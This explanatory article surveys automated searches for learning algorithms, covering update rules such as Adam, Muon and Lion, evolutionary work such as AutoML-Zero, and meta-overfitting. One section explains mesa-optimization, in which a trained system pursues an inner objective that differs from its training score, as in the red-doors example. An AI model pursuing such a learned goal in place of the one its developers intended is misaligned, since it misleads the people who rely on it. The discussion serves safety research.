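# Automated search that rediscovers learning algorithms

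## Two loops: a search on the outside, a learner on the inside

A learning algorithm is a procedure that gets better at a task by using data. People designed most of the ones in use today by working out and testing formulas for adjusting a model after each batch of examples. Since the late 1980s, some researchers have tried to have computers do this work by searching over possible learning algorithms and keeping those that learn best. The field is called meta-learning, "learning to learn" or, when the aim is to automate the engineer's job, AutoML. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using an evolutionary algorithm to find networks that take their own weights as input and predict changes to them.

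Engineers hope this work will lead to better training methods. It is also relevant to the AI safety question of whether selecting systems purely for performance will produce some that contain a learning or planning process of their own, perhaps with its own goal.

### What an update rule does

A neural network is a large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers, its weights. A loss function measures how wrong the output is. The gradient gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases, so moving every weight a little way against its gradient should lower the loss. That is gradient descent:

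w ← w − learning rate × gradient

A model with a single weight w predicts y as w × x. Its only training example is x = 2 and y = 6, so the right weight is 3. Training starts at w = 1, where the prediction is 2, the error is −4, and the loss, which is the squared error, is 16. The gradient is 2 × error × x, or −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight moves to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. With a learning rate of 0.25, the weight jumps to 5, where the loss is 16 again, and the next step takes it back to 1, so it alternates between 1 and 5 forever.

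Real networks have up to billions of weights, and their training data is far too large to process at every step, so each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch. *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms* (Ruder, 2016) gives 50 to 256 examples as a common batch size. These estimates are noisy. The loss also often curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, so plain gradient descent zigzags across the steep directions and moves slowly along the shallow ones.

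Momentum is the usual remedy. The rule keeps a running velocity, adds the new step to about 0.9 of the old velocity, and moves the weight by the total. Steps in the same direction therefore build up, while steps in opposite directions cancel. Ruder compares momentum to a ball rolling downhill, and like the ball, the weight can overshoot. In the example above, the second step with momentum is 0.72 left over from the first plus 0.48 from the new gradient, which puts the weight at 3. The leftover velocity then carries it to 4.08.

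Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, added a separate step size for each weight. Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g
s ← 0.999 s + 0.001 g²
w ← w − learning rate × m / √s

Both averages start at zero, so they are too small early in training. Adam corrects them by dividing m by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and s by 1 − 0.999ᵗ at step t, before using them in the last line. (A tiny constant added to √s prevents division by zero.) On the first step of the example, the corrected averages are −16 and 256, their ratio m / √s is −1, and the weight moves by the learning rate, which is 0.001 by default. It would have moved just as far if the gradient had been a thousand times smaller. Later, if successive gradients differ in sign, m shrinks relative to √s and the steps get shorter even though the learning rate stays the same.

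Adam is the rule that automated searches usually try to beat. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a variant called AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, as the unchallenged default for nearly a decade. Its first serious rival is Muon, another rule designed by people, which treats a layer's weights as a matrix rather than as separate numbers. The developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 used Muon for pretraining.

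Whether Muon or AdamW is better depends on what one measures. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared them on small language and vision models. Muon won every main comparison when both were given the same amount of data. When both were given the same training time, AdamW did better on language, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of its time. AdamW was also the safer choice for someone who could try only one setting. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that Muon's best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's, so comparing the two at AdamW's rate would have put Muon at a disadvantage. An automated search makes this kind of comparison thousands or millions of times, and all of these difficulties apply to it.

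### Scoring whole training runs

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, write the training step in a form that shows where a search can get in:

w ← w − U(gradient; θ)

U is the update rule, and θ is its settings. In plain gradient descent, U multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, which is the only setting in θ. A more elaborate U could be a long formula or a small neural network.

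In the inner loop, a model trains on a task with U held fixed. When the run ends, the outer loop scores the result, for example by its loss on examples held back from training, then alters U and starts another run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the inner loop as working through the examples of one task and the outer loop as working through a set of tasks. Hospedales and colleagues point out that the inner loop depends on the learning strategy set by the outer loop and cannot change it during training. The outer score can also measure speed of learning or robustness instead of accuracy, and the search will favour versions of U that do well on whatever it measures.

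Even the one-weight model can have an outer loop that searches over learning rates. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the right weight by 1 − 8 × learning rate. The search would therefore select 0.125, which makes that factor zero and solves the task in a single step. However, the resulting rule fails on a similar task, x = 4 and y = 12. The right weight is still 3, but the factor becomes 1 − 32 × 0.125 = −3, so the error triples in size at every step and training diverges.

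This danger persists because the search takes so much compute. Every score requires a training run, and a search may need an enormous number of scores, so researchers usually search on proxy tasks, which are small stand-ins that take less compute than the large task they care about.

### Evolution and learning within a lifetime

Biology had two loops long before computers did. Natural selection changes inherited nervous systems over generations, and an animal with a suitable nervous system learns within its own lifetime. Its offspring inherit the ability to learn but not what it learned.

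Biologists can run the outer loop deliberately. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* (Kraaijeveld, Oostra and colleagues, 2018) describes such an experiment on a parasitic wasp. Females laid eggs in host pupae on a yellow or a blue background. A day later each wasp went into a tube with one yellow and one blue end, and the experimenters bred the next generation only from those that chose the colour they had been trained on. Within ten generations learning had improved in all four selected lines, while four control lines showed no consistent change. The selected wasps also learned better with cues and rewards that had not been used in the selection. The wasps could already learn before the experiment began, though, so selection improved an existing ability.

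A similar attempt with fruit flies failed. Hamlin, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*, trained flies to link a smell with sugar and bred from those that then picked the correct arm of a maze twice, four hours apart. After ten generations, the selected flies chose correctly 52.1% of the time in the learning test and the controls 50.8%, which is no real difference. But the selected flies had become more likely to climb, and 74.9% of them left the starting chamber in that test, against 51.7% of controls. A fly that stayed at the bottom could not pass, whatever it had learned, so the outer score rewarded climbing as well as learning. Climbing was far more heritable than learning in this population, which made it easier for selection to improve.

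In a simulation it is possible to see exactly what selection had to work with. Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, gave each of 1,000 simulated foragers a ten-node network that predicts the quality of food from a cue. At the start of its life a forager could spend time sampling food and correcting four of its network's weights by a simple rule:

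change in weight = learning rate × (actual quality − predicted quality) × activity of the sending node

Offspring inherited the starting weights, the learning rate and the length of the learning period, with occasional mutations, but not the corrected weights. When the link between cue and quality shifted a long way every generation, foragers that could not learn did no better than random choice. When learning could evolve and the link shifted every generation, the learning period settled at around 17 steps out of a life of 500. When the shifts were small and came once in a hundred generations, learning tended to disappear, because the inherited weights were good enough and learning took time away from eating.

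In a population of random networks, learning brings no benefit, so selection can remove it before it becomes useful. To prevent this, the researchers imposed a learning period of 20 steps for the first 10,000 generations. They had also written the correction rule themselves, so selection did much less than discover learning. It found a set of weights on which the rule works well, how fast to apply the rule, and for how long.

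### Mesa-optimizers, and two meanings of "learned optimizer"

Most of the vocabulary for the safety question comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. Behaviour alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself does none.

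Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through possible weights for a low loss. If it produces a network that is itself an optimizer, that network is called a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*, below instead of above). The goal that guides the network's own search is its inner objective, or "mesa-objective" in the original. No programmer writes this goal down. It is whatever goal gave good results in training, and it may differ from the score that training used. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach doors" and "reach red things" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that had learned the second goal would go to the red objects instead of the doors.

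They illustrate the idea with evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced humans who sometimes decide not to have children. They offer this as an analogy and expect it to fail under close scrutiny. How much it proves about machine learning is still disputed.

They also give a reason why selection might favour systems that search for themselves. Suppose training has a fixed budget of optimization, measured in bits, and must prepare a system for many situations that each need a different response. Training has to divide the bits it uses for ready-made responses among the situations, whereas a search procedure built into the system works at full strength in each one. As an invented example, let the budget be 1,000 bits, and let a search procedure worth 20 bits per situation take 300 bits to build. With 10 situations, ready-made responses alone get 100 bits each, while the procedure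 plus a share of the remaining 700 bits gives 90 per situation. With 100 situations, the figures are 10 and 27. The simulated foragers fit this pattern, since they kept their ability to learn where the world changed often. But the model assumes that training can find the procedure, and the start-up problem shows how that can fail.

In machine learning, "learned optimizer" usually means an update rule in the form of a neural network that an outer loop has trained. VeLO, for example, was deliberately built to adjust another model's weights. Hubinger and colleagues explicitly exclude such systems. They study optimization that arises because it helps with some other task, whether or not anybody intended it.

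An inner learner also differs from a mesa-optimizer. A network that internally fits a small model to its input by gradient descent may count as a mesa-optimizer, but its inner objective would be a prediction error, which is very different from a plan to bring something about in the world. The word "explicitly" is also hard to apply here, because the one-weight model learns by repeatedly applying 2 × error × x, and a program can do that without ever computing the squared error it is reducing.

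### Three ways to get an inner learner

In the most common design, people write the model, the training loop and the gradient calculation, and the outer loop supplies the update rule, U. This design produced VeLO and also Lion, an update formula found by a program search at Google. Because there is always some update rule, the design guarantees an inner learner, and the search determines only how well it learns.

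A search can instead write the whole program. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) started from empty programs and built them out of basic mathematical operations, with no gradients provided. Although the programs didn't have to learn, each had a part named Learn, which the surrounding code ran after every training example with the correct answer available. The search had to find the contents of that part, but people had already decided when learning would take place and what information it would have.

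Learning can also arise in a network trained only to do tasks. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to set the weights of a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step in its internal activity. After training, the network could keep learning with its weights frozen, because the learning took place in that activity. The researchers intended this. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) looked for the same kind of learning in networks trained simply to predict the next item in a sequence, and proposed that such training installs a gradient-based learning procedure as a by-product. This case is the closest to what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind.

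The position of the inner loop is not enough to tell these designs apart. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024), a network also learns while it reads its input, one level below ordinary training, and from outside it resembles the network with frozen weights. But the designers built this inner training step into the architecture, so its presence is not evidence that training produces learners on its own.

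### Four questions for every experiment

People can supply the search with anything from a list of arithmetic operations to a nearly complete learner with one formula missing. Real and colleagues argue that human-designed components bias a search towards human-designed algorithms, so when a search rich in such components finds a familiar algorithm, that is weak evidence that the algorithm is natural or inevitable.

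The difficulty of the search depends on how much of the learning rule is left for it to find. Setting a learning rate and inventing the idea of correcting an error both count loosely as "discovering a learning rule", but the second is far harder. In the AutoML-Zero search space, programs that learn even a trivial task can be as rare as one in 10¹².

To show that selection reliably produces learners, researchers need to report how many independent runs produced them and how many failed, because a single successful program may be the best of hundreds of attempts. Kozielska and Weissing repeated each simulation with different random starts. Under some conditions, learning survived in some runs and vanished in others with identical settings.

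A discovered rule may not work beyond the tasks used in the search. The wasps' improvement carried over to new cues, but the learning rate of 0.125 failed when x changed from 2 to 4. Meta-overfitting occurs when a discovered rule keeps improving on the proxy tasks while getting worse on larger ones. Hospedales and colleagues, who use the term more broadly for any failure to carry over to new tasks, say it is relatively common, especially when the search had only a few tasks to work with.

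## Evolving a whole learning algorithm from basic arithmetic

### Two early searches for a learning rule

Researchers were evolving learning rules for small networks thirty years before AutoML-Zero. Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, used networks with a single layer, where every input connects directly to one output. After each example, a formula changed the weight w of each connection. The formula added up ten terms, each with its own coefficient: w, the input a, the output o, the correct answer t, and the six products of two different quantities from these four. A string of 35 bits set the coefficients and an overall scale. The search started with forty random strings and ran for 1,000 generations of selection, recombination and mutation. Each string was scored by how well networks with random starting weights did after ten passes through the examples, averaged over 20 tasks.

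The initial strings scored around 50%, which is chance. After 1,000 generations the best rules averaged 92.3% over ten runs, and two of the runs had found the delta rule, a standard rule designed by people:

change in w = learning rate × a × (t − o)

This is the correction that trained the one-weight model, applied to every connection. It scored 98.0% with a learning rate of 4 and 89.6% with a learning rate of 1. Chalmers estimates that about a fifth of such runs find it. Roughly one in 1.5 million of the possible strings encodes some version of the rule, and a run tests at most 40,000 strings, so random sampling of that many strings would find it less than 3% of the time. But Chalmers had chosen the ten terms knowing that they were enough to write the delta rule.

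Chalmers also varied the number of tasks used to evolve the rules. Rules evolved on a single task scored 89.7% on that task and 53% on ten new ones, barely above chance. With about ten tasks, the two scores were nearly equal. A rule evolved on one task appears to learn, because it changes the network's weights after every example. Chalmers instead compares this process to the development of an innate ability, because the inherited rule already holds information about that task and the examples only trigger it.

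Chalmers's search could change the coefficients of the rule but not its form. *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule* (Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier, 1994) let the form change too, by using genetic programming, which evolves formulas or programs. The best rule it found resembled backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients in a network with several layers, but with one term cubed. This rule beat backpropagation on the tasks they tried. The search built its rules from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, but as Real and colleagues point out, it was given a neural network with its gradients already calculated. AutoML-Zero does not provide its search with a network or gradients.

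### How AutoML-Zero works

AutoML-Zero represents a learning algorithm as a program with three functions. Setup runs once and can put starting values into memory. Predict receives the features of an example, such as the pixel values of an image, and must write its prediction to a fixed place in memory. Learn runs next, with the correct answer (the label) also in memory. The surrounding code runs Predict and then Learn on each training example. It then runs only Predict on a separate set of validation examples to get the outer score. When a program trains on several tasks, the search uses the median of its scores.

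The memory has numbered slots for single numbers, vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (grids of numbers). Every slot starts at zero and keeps its contents from one function call to the next, so Learn can change a value that Predict uses on the next example. Slots have no preset roles such as weight or learning rate; these depend on how a program uses them.

Each instruction applies one of 65 operations to the contents of some slots and writes the result to another. The researchers chose the operations by imagining a school curriculum that stops just before calculus. The list covers arithmetic, trigonometry, vectors and matrices, maximum and minimum, averages and random numbers. It contains no derivatives, so a program that follows a gradient must compute the gradient from simpler operations. Some of the operations suit neural networks very well, though. Taking the maximum of a number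 and zero gives the ReLU, a function that many networks apply inside their layers. The list also includes the ReLU's derivative, a step function equal to 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones.

The search method is regularized evolution. Each population holds between 100 and 1,000 programs. In every cycle, the search picks ten at random, copies the one with the best outer score, usually mutates the copy, and adds it to the population. It then deletes the oldest program, however good it is, so code can last only by being copied into new programs. There are three kinds of mutation:

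- inserting a random instruction or removing one, with removal twice as likely, to stop programs from growing needlessly;
- replacing all the instructions in one function with random ones;
- changing one part of one instruction, such as the slot it reads from or the value of a constant.

Most mutations make a program worse or make no difference, so the search has to test a huge number of programs. One processor core tests 2,000 to 10,000 per second, partly because the tasks are so small. The search also saves time by detecting duplicates, which often arise when a mutation has no effect, such as adding an instruction that writes to a slot no other instruction reads. Before scoring a program, the search runs it for 10 training steps and 10 validation examples and turns the 20 predictions into a short fingerprint. If the fingerprint matches that of an earlier program, the search reuses the old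 score. This makes the search about four times faster. It keeps the duplicate in the population because two programs that behave identically now may behave differently after another mutation.

Stopping training early for programs that are doing badly gives a further fivefold gain. Finally, the search runs on hundreds or thousands of cores, each with its own population, and the cores swap randomly chosen programs through a central server, which the researchers call migration.

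### How rare working programs are

To measure the difficulty of the search, Real and colleagues generated random programs and counted how many did better than a hand-designed reference. Their easiest task was linear regression, where the answer is a weighted sum of eight input numbers and the program has to find the weights. Only about one random program in 10⁷ was good enough. In the hardest cases that random search could still solve, the rate was one in 10¹². At 10,000 programs per second, a single core would need an average of 17 minutes to find a good enough program for the easiest task and about three years for the hardest cases.

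These figures come from a simplified search space. The researchers allowed only the operations that a known solution needs and fixed the length of each function to match that solution. They say random search would have found nothing without these restrictions. Good programs must be even rarer in the full space.

Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on linear regression, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder, reaching tens of thousands of times according to a blog post by Real and colleagues. Evolution does better because it can build on a partly correct program, such as one that predicts with badly chosen constants but still beats an empty program. Random search has to produce all the necessary instructions at once.

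### The rediscovered network, line by line

For a harder test, the researchers generated the correct answers with a "teacher", a two-layer neural network with random weights. It computes several weighted sums of its inputs, one for each hidden node, replaces negative sums with zero (the ReLU), and then adds up the results with a second set of weights. Random search could no longer find a solution, but evolution found a program that does the teacher's calculation and also learns the weights.

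The program's three lines of Predict and eight lines of Learn are short enough to work through with small numbers. In the table, x is the input, y is the label, M holds the first-layer weights and u holds the second-layer weights. The example has two inputs, two hidden nodes (A and B) and a learning rate of 0.1, while the evolved program uses a learning rate of 4.1 and random starting weights. The example starts with x = (1, 2), y = 2, u = (0.5, 1), and first-layer weights of (1, 0.5) for A and (1, −1) for B.

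| Line | Calculation | Result (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Predict 1 | weighted sums z = M × x | 2, −1 |
| Predict 2 | hidden values h = maximum of 0 and z | 2, 0 |
| Predict 3 | prediction p = sum of h × u | 1 |
| Learn 1 | switch g = 1 if z is positive, 0 if negative | 1, 0 |
| Learn 2 | error e = y − p | 1 |
| Learn 3 | scaled error r = learning rate × e | 0.1 |
| Learn 4 | change in second layer d = r × g | 0.1, 0 |
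| Learn 5 | signal for first layer k = d × u | 0.05, 0 |
| Learn 6 | change in first layer = k × each input | (0.05, 0.1), (0, 0) |
| Learn 7 | add that change to M | (1.05, 0.6), (1, −1) |
| Learn 8 | add d to u | 0.6, 1 |

With the new weights, A's hidden value is 2.25 and the prediction is 2.25 × 0.6 = 1.35, closer to the label of 2. Node B did not contribute to the prediction, so its weights stay the same.

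The program changes the first layer exactly as gradient descent would, with a factor of 2 absorbed into the learning rate. How much a first-layer weight affects the prediction depends on its input and on the second-layer weight of its node, and lines 5 and 6 multiply the scaled error by both. This is backpropagation, since the program passes the error back through the second layer to compute the change to the first.

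The change to the second layer, however, differs from the true gradient step. Raising u by a small amount raises the prediction by h times that amount, so the true step is r × h, which is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for node A. The evolved program uses r × g, which is 0.1. The factor g shows whether a node is active but not how active it is. If A's hidden value were 0.01 instead of 2, the true step would be 0.001 and the evolved one would still be 0.1.

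Because h is never negative, the evolved step never points the wrong way, so small enough steps still reduce the error. It may even help at the beginning, because the program starts with first-layer weights of around a hundred-millionth. These make every hidden value almost zero, so a true gradient step would leave the second layer practically unchanged on the first example. In their code comments, the researchers call this line approximate, although their caption says that the program implements backpropagation by gradient descent. *GEVO-ML* (2023), a later project in the same field, describes the result more cautiously as similar to stochastic gradient descent.

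The researchers made this program much easier to find by restricting the search. As in the simpler tests, they allowed only the operations that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent uses, which left eight for Learn. They also fixed the function lengths at 21 instructions for Setup, three for Predict and nine for Learn. The teacher's calculation takes exactly three instructions, and Learn needs nine to compute the fully correct gradient. The program came from a single experiment, so it shows that evolution can find backpropagation under these conditions, but not how often it would.

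### One task or a hundred

The result depended on how many tasks the researchers used to score programs. When they used one task, with one teacher, evolution found the teacher's formula and stored the teacher's weights in the program as constants, so the program predicted very well without learning anything. When they used 100 tasks, each with a different teacher, constants that suited one task were wrong for the other 99. A program could then do well only by working out the weights from the examples, and evolution produced backpropagation.

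Chalmers had found the same effect with far simpler rules. It also agrees with the results from the simulated foragers, which lost the ability to learn when their world hardly changed. Chalmers's experiment was better controlled, with ten runs for each number of tasks and a test on new tasks. The AutoML-Zero run that found backpropagation split its thousand cores into four groups, which scored programs on 1, 5, 22 and 100 tasks, so the easier settings may have helped produce code that was later useful in the harder ones.

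### From empty programs to image classification

The researchers next removed most of the restrictions. Programs started empty and could grow, and Predict and Learn could each contain any of 58 types of operation. The tasks came from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and from the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each task was to tell two classes apart, and the search used 36 of the 45 possible pairs. To save compute, the researchers used smaller proxy tasks, in which random projections reduced each image to between 8 and 256 numbers. A typical run took five days on 10,000 cores, equivalent to about 137 years on one core.

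According to the blog post, the search first produced simple linear formulas with fixed weights. It then found a flawed form of gradient descent that learned the weights, and later mutations repaired it. On the nine pairs of classes kept out of the search, the best programs from 13 of 20 runs beat a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. Programs from the other seven runs may still have learned, but less well.

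The researchers tested the single best program on full-size images, which have 3,072 numbers each. It classified 84.06% correctly, against 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for logistic regression, a standard linear method. All three had the same amount of compute for search and tuning. The program was also more accurate than both on three other image collections, beating the network by 0.4 to 3 percentage points.

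The program makes two noisy copies of the input, a and b, by adding random numbers to one and subtracting the same numbers from the other. It then multiplies each number in a by each number in b and adds up the products, each with its own weight. This formula is called bilinear, whereas an ordinary linear classifier has one weight for each input number. At full image size, the program has about 9.4 million weights. It calculates the gradient correctly and then normalizes it, dividing it by its length so that a large error does not produce a huge step.

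The evolved program's last feature is a running total of all the weights it has had during training. At the end of Predict, the program replaces its current weights with this total, and at the start of Learn it restores them. The two functions alternate during training, so the swap has no effect. During validation Learn never runs, so the total stays in place and the program in effect predicts with an average of its past weights. Weight averaging was already known, but this program receives no input indicating whether it is in training or validation. Its behaviour changes only because the surrounding code calls the functions in a different order. Gillard, Jonany and colleagues (2023) note in *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* that AutoML-Zero can produce code whose effects show up only in validation, so a reliable fingerprint of a program has to sample both phases.

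Real and colleagues measured what each part contributed by removing the parts one at a time and retuning the program. Accuracy fell by 4.11% without the weight total, more than twice the program's lead over the two-layer network. It fell by 1.46% without the bilinear formula, 1.20% without the normalized gradient and only 0.16% without the noise. All four ideas were already known in some form, and the researchers wrote in the blog post that they had yet to evolve a fundamentally new algorithm.

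People also had to help some of the evolved programs work on larger images. One program used the length of a vector as its learning rate because that length happened to be a good value on the small tasks. With larger inputs, the length changed and accuracy dropped sharply. The researchers had to read the code to find such lines, replace them with constants and retune the constants.

### How often the search succeeds

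The most useful evidence on reliability comes from experiments that Real and colleagues repeated many times. One set measured how often the search produced a program more accurate than a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. The search started from empty programs, but the researchers again allowed only the operations such a network needs, and they shrank each image to 16 numbers. They ran each setting 30 times on 1,000 processes and 100 times on fewer.

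| Search method (each row adds to the one above) | 1,000 processes | 100 processes | 10 processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularized evolution | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With migration | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With duplicate detection | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| With half of the processes on MNIST | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| With early stopping of weak programs | 53% | 10% | 0% |

Even the best search, with the right operations supplied, failed in about half of its runs, and the basic method never succeeded. Including MNIST tasks in the search helped, even though the final test used only CIFAR-10 images. The benefit probably came from the variety of tasks, since searching entirely on MNIST never succeeded.

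Beating a two-layer network is a demanding test of whether a program learns. Beating logistic regression is an easier test, but still hard to pass without learning. In another 100 runs of about 12 hours each, on 100 processes, 59% produced a program that beat logistic regression and 11% produced one that beat the network, so some kind of learner is evidently much easier to find than a good one.

Another set of experiments began with the evolved two-layer network in the population, to test how the search would adapt it. Each condition and each control had 30 runs.

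When programs had only 80 training examples, 8 of the 30 runs added random noise inside the ReLU, which makes it harder for a network to memorize its examples. None of the control runs, which had 800 examples, did so. With only 10 passes through the data, all 30 runs found a way to lower the learning rate during training, compared with 3 of the 30 controls, which had 100 passes. One program replaced the learning rate with its arctangent at each step, which lowers it from 0.37 to 0.354 and then to 0.340. When the task had ten classes instead of two, 24 runs calculated the learning rate from the average of the network's weights, while none of the two-class controls did. The researchers do not know why this helps.

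These adaptations match the conditions of the search too closely to be luck, and the one for short training appeared every time. But every run started with a working learner. Selection reliably improved an update rule under a clear pressure, which is much easier than producing one from nothing.

### What the researchers supplied

AutoML-Zero kept the framework of supervised learning, in which a program trains on examples with known answers. The search started with a Learn function that could hold an update rule, labels that gave the rule the information it needed, and a training loop. Programs with hard-coded weights could score well without learning, but searching over many tasks strongly favored programs with an update rule.

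The code processes one example at a time, so the search cannot find methods that compare examples within a batch. It also has no loops, so each layer of a deeper network would have to evolve separately. Real and colleagues acknowledge this remaining bias and say that adding loops or function calls might make deeper networks easier to find.

### Wider and faster searches since 2020

The most direct successor removes the Learn function. Kelly, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch*, evolved programs to control simulated robots. Each program has one function that sets starting values and another that chooses the robot's next action. It receives observations such as joint angles, but no labels or rewards. The outer loop uses rewards only to rank the programs. Any adjustment during a robot's "lifetime" has to come from what the program keeps in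 memory.

One task was to keep a four-legged robot walking after all the joints in one randomly chosen leg stopped working. The search could add up to six extra functions, each running only under a certain condition. Only searches with these functions produced a program that kept the robot walking smoothly whichever leg failed, and it took 20 repeats to get one. The robot fell over in most cases when controlled by the neural networks that the researchers trained for comparison. The successful program reduces each observation to one of four states. These states follow a regular rhythm while the robot walks normally, and a broken leg disrupts that rhythm. The researchers suspect this disruption triggers the change in movement.

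The second task was to balance a pole on a moving cart while the slope of the track, the strength of the motor or the friction in the joint changed. Only programs evolved with such changes adapted to them. One of these programs has fixed coefficients, and only its three running totals of past observations and actions vary. Kelly and colleagues show that it is mathematically a small recurrent network, so it adapts through its memory, as did the recurrent network with frozen weights that learned from its activity. This is a modest kind of learning, because the program copes with kinds of change that were already present during the search. In preliminary tests, however, adding noise and hiding some observations during the search produced programs that could also handle new kinds of change.

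Gillard and colleagues tested duplicate detection in four kinds of automated search, including AutoML-Zero. It made all four faster, and the final results were as good or better, including on data the searches had not used. *GEVO-ML* evolves code in a standard compiler format instead of a custom set of operations, so it can work on models from any machine-learning framework. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) used a search space similar to AutoML-Zero's but looked only for an update rule for training full-size networks, and found one called Lion.

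By 2026 the main line of work had moved to programs written by language models. *RecRSI* (2026) traces this development from AutoML-Zero to systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes the code. Researchers are also trying to produce more tasks for algorithm discovery, which *DiscoGen* (2026) generates automatically.

The new searches test far fewer programs. *MLEvolve* (2026), which uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to design machine-learning solutions, allows at most 500 search steps per task and up to 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor. At its top speed, AutoML-Zero tested 500 programs in a twentieth of a second on a single core. A language model can work with so few attempts because it has already learned the published algorithms, which is the kind of human influence that AutoML-Zero was meant to reduce.

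## Searching for a better optimizer formula: Lion

AutoML-Zero's search had to find the model, the gradient calculation and the update rule together, whereas the experiments that led to Lion searched only for the update rule. That design guarantees an inner learner, so the experiments instead test whether selection can improve on the best learners people have designed, and whether an improvement on small tasks carries over to large ones.

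### Neural Optimizer Search

Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a recurrent network, called the controller, to write update formulas. The controller makes five choices at a time: two inputs, a function to apply to each, and an operation that combines the results. The resulting expression can be the final update or an input for the next five choices. The inputs include the gradient g, its running average m, the signs of both (1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one), and the complete updates of Adam and of RMSProp, an older rule. The researchers gave each search only some of the inputs, functions and operations, which typically left between a million and 100 billion possible formulas.

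The search program scored each formula by using it to train a small image network for five passes through the CIFAR-10 photographs, after a quick trial of seven learning rates. The network's accuracy on 5,000 held-back images was the reward, and reinforcement learning made the controller more likely to write formulas that scored well. A search usually took less than a day on 100 processors.

Many of the best formulas contained sign(g) × sign(m), which is 1 when the new gradient agrees with its recent average and −1 when it does not. In the rule called PowerSign, this product is an exponent:

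w ← w − learning rate × e^(sign(g) × sign(m)) × g

The step is about 2.7 times the plain gradient step when the two agree and about 0.37 times when they disagree. A related rule, AddSign, doubles the step when they agree and cancels it when they disagree. The same rules, without further searching, improved accuracy by up to 0.4% on ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

Despite their earlier gains, PowerSign and AddSign did worse than AdamW when the Google team that later found Lion used them to train newer image networks. The team also pointed out that the earlier search treated the running averages as fixed inputs, so no formula could change how they accumulate.

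### A search that starts from AdamW

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* removed that restriction. Each candidate in its search is a short program that runs once per training step. The program receives the weights w, the gradient g, a learning rate lr that follows a preset schedule, and two stored variables, m and v, which start at zero. It returns the update and new values for m and v. The search does not fix the roles of m and v in advance, but because there are only two, no candidate needs more memory than Adam. Programs can use 45 mathematical functions (an appendix counts 43), from addition to the hyperbolic cosine.

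The search uses regularized evolution, as AutoML-Zero does, but every population begins with copies of AdamW instead of empty programs. The researchers had good reason to start from AdamW, because the best of more than two million random programs they scored on a task that needs little compute was still far worse. They also compared evolution with random search and with a search that changed only the constants in AdamW, giving each alternative four times as much compute. Evolution beat both on average over five runs, so its advantage came from changing the form of the rule as well as its settings.

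But the search's results varied a lot from run to run, so the team ran five searches starting from AdamW, then another round starting from the best program found. The second round helped because scores tended to stop rising after about 300,000 programs.

A technique called abstract execution kept the cost down. Before running a program, the computer traces which functions act on which inputs, without calculating any actual values. The trace has three uses:

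- It reveals errors, such as adding arrays of incompatible shapes. In early trials, the search made no progress unless the team filtered these out.
- It detects duplicates without the short test run that AutoML-Zero needed. By the end of a search, about 89% of new programs could reuse an earlier score, which cut the cost roughly tenfold.
- It shows which lines never affect the output. These made up about 70% of the lines late in a search. The search keeps them because a later mutation may put them to use.

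A single search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but scored only 20,000 to 30,000 of them. Scoring each one took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU v2 chips. Including repeat searches, the work took about 3,000 chip-days, or more than eight years on a single chip.

### Meta-overfitting

Training on each proxy task took 20 minutes. The image proxy was a three-layer network trained on a tenth of ImageNet, with the pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and the language proxy was a two-layer network. The target tasks, for which engineers want a better optimizer, could be more than 10,000 times larger and take days on 512 newer chips.

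To see whether progress carried over, the team also tested programs from the search on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. At first, scores on both tasks improved. Later, only the proxy score kept rising, a problem called meta-overfitting. This began about 15% of the way through one run and about 90% of the way through another.

Of 50 runs, half began to meta-overfit early, while a long tail did so much later. The runs that meta-overfitted later also produced the programs that did best on the larger task. The proxy score rose whether or not a run was meta-overfitting, so it could not be used to detect the problem. An engineer who took the top-scoring program at the end of the search would often have picked a worse one than the search had already found.

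The remedy was a series of larger tests. Programs that did well on the proxy went on to a task ten times larger, and only those that beat the baseline there went on to one a hundred times larger. This saved compute because most programs failed before the largest tests. Evolution on the proxy was therefore only part of the outer loop, which also included selection by the larger tests that people designed after seeing where the first stage went wrong.

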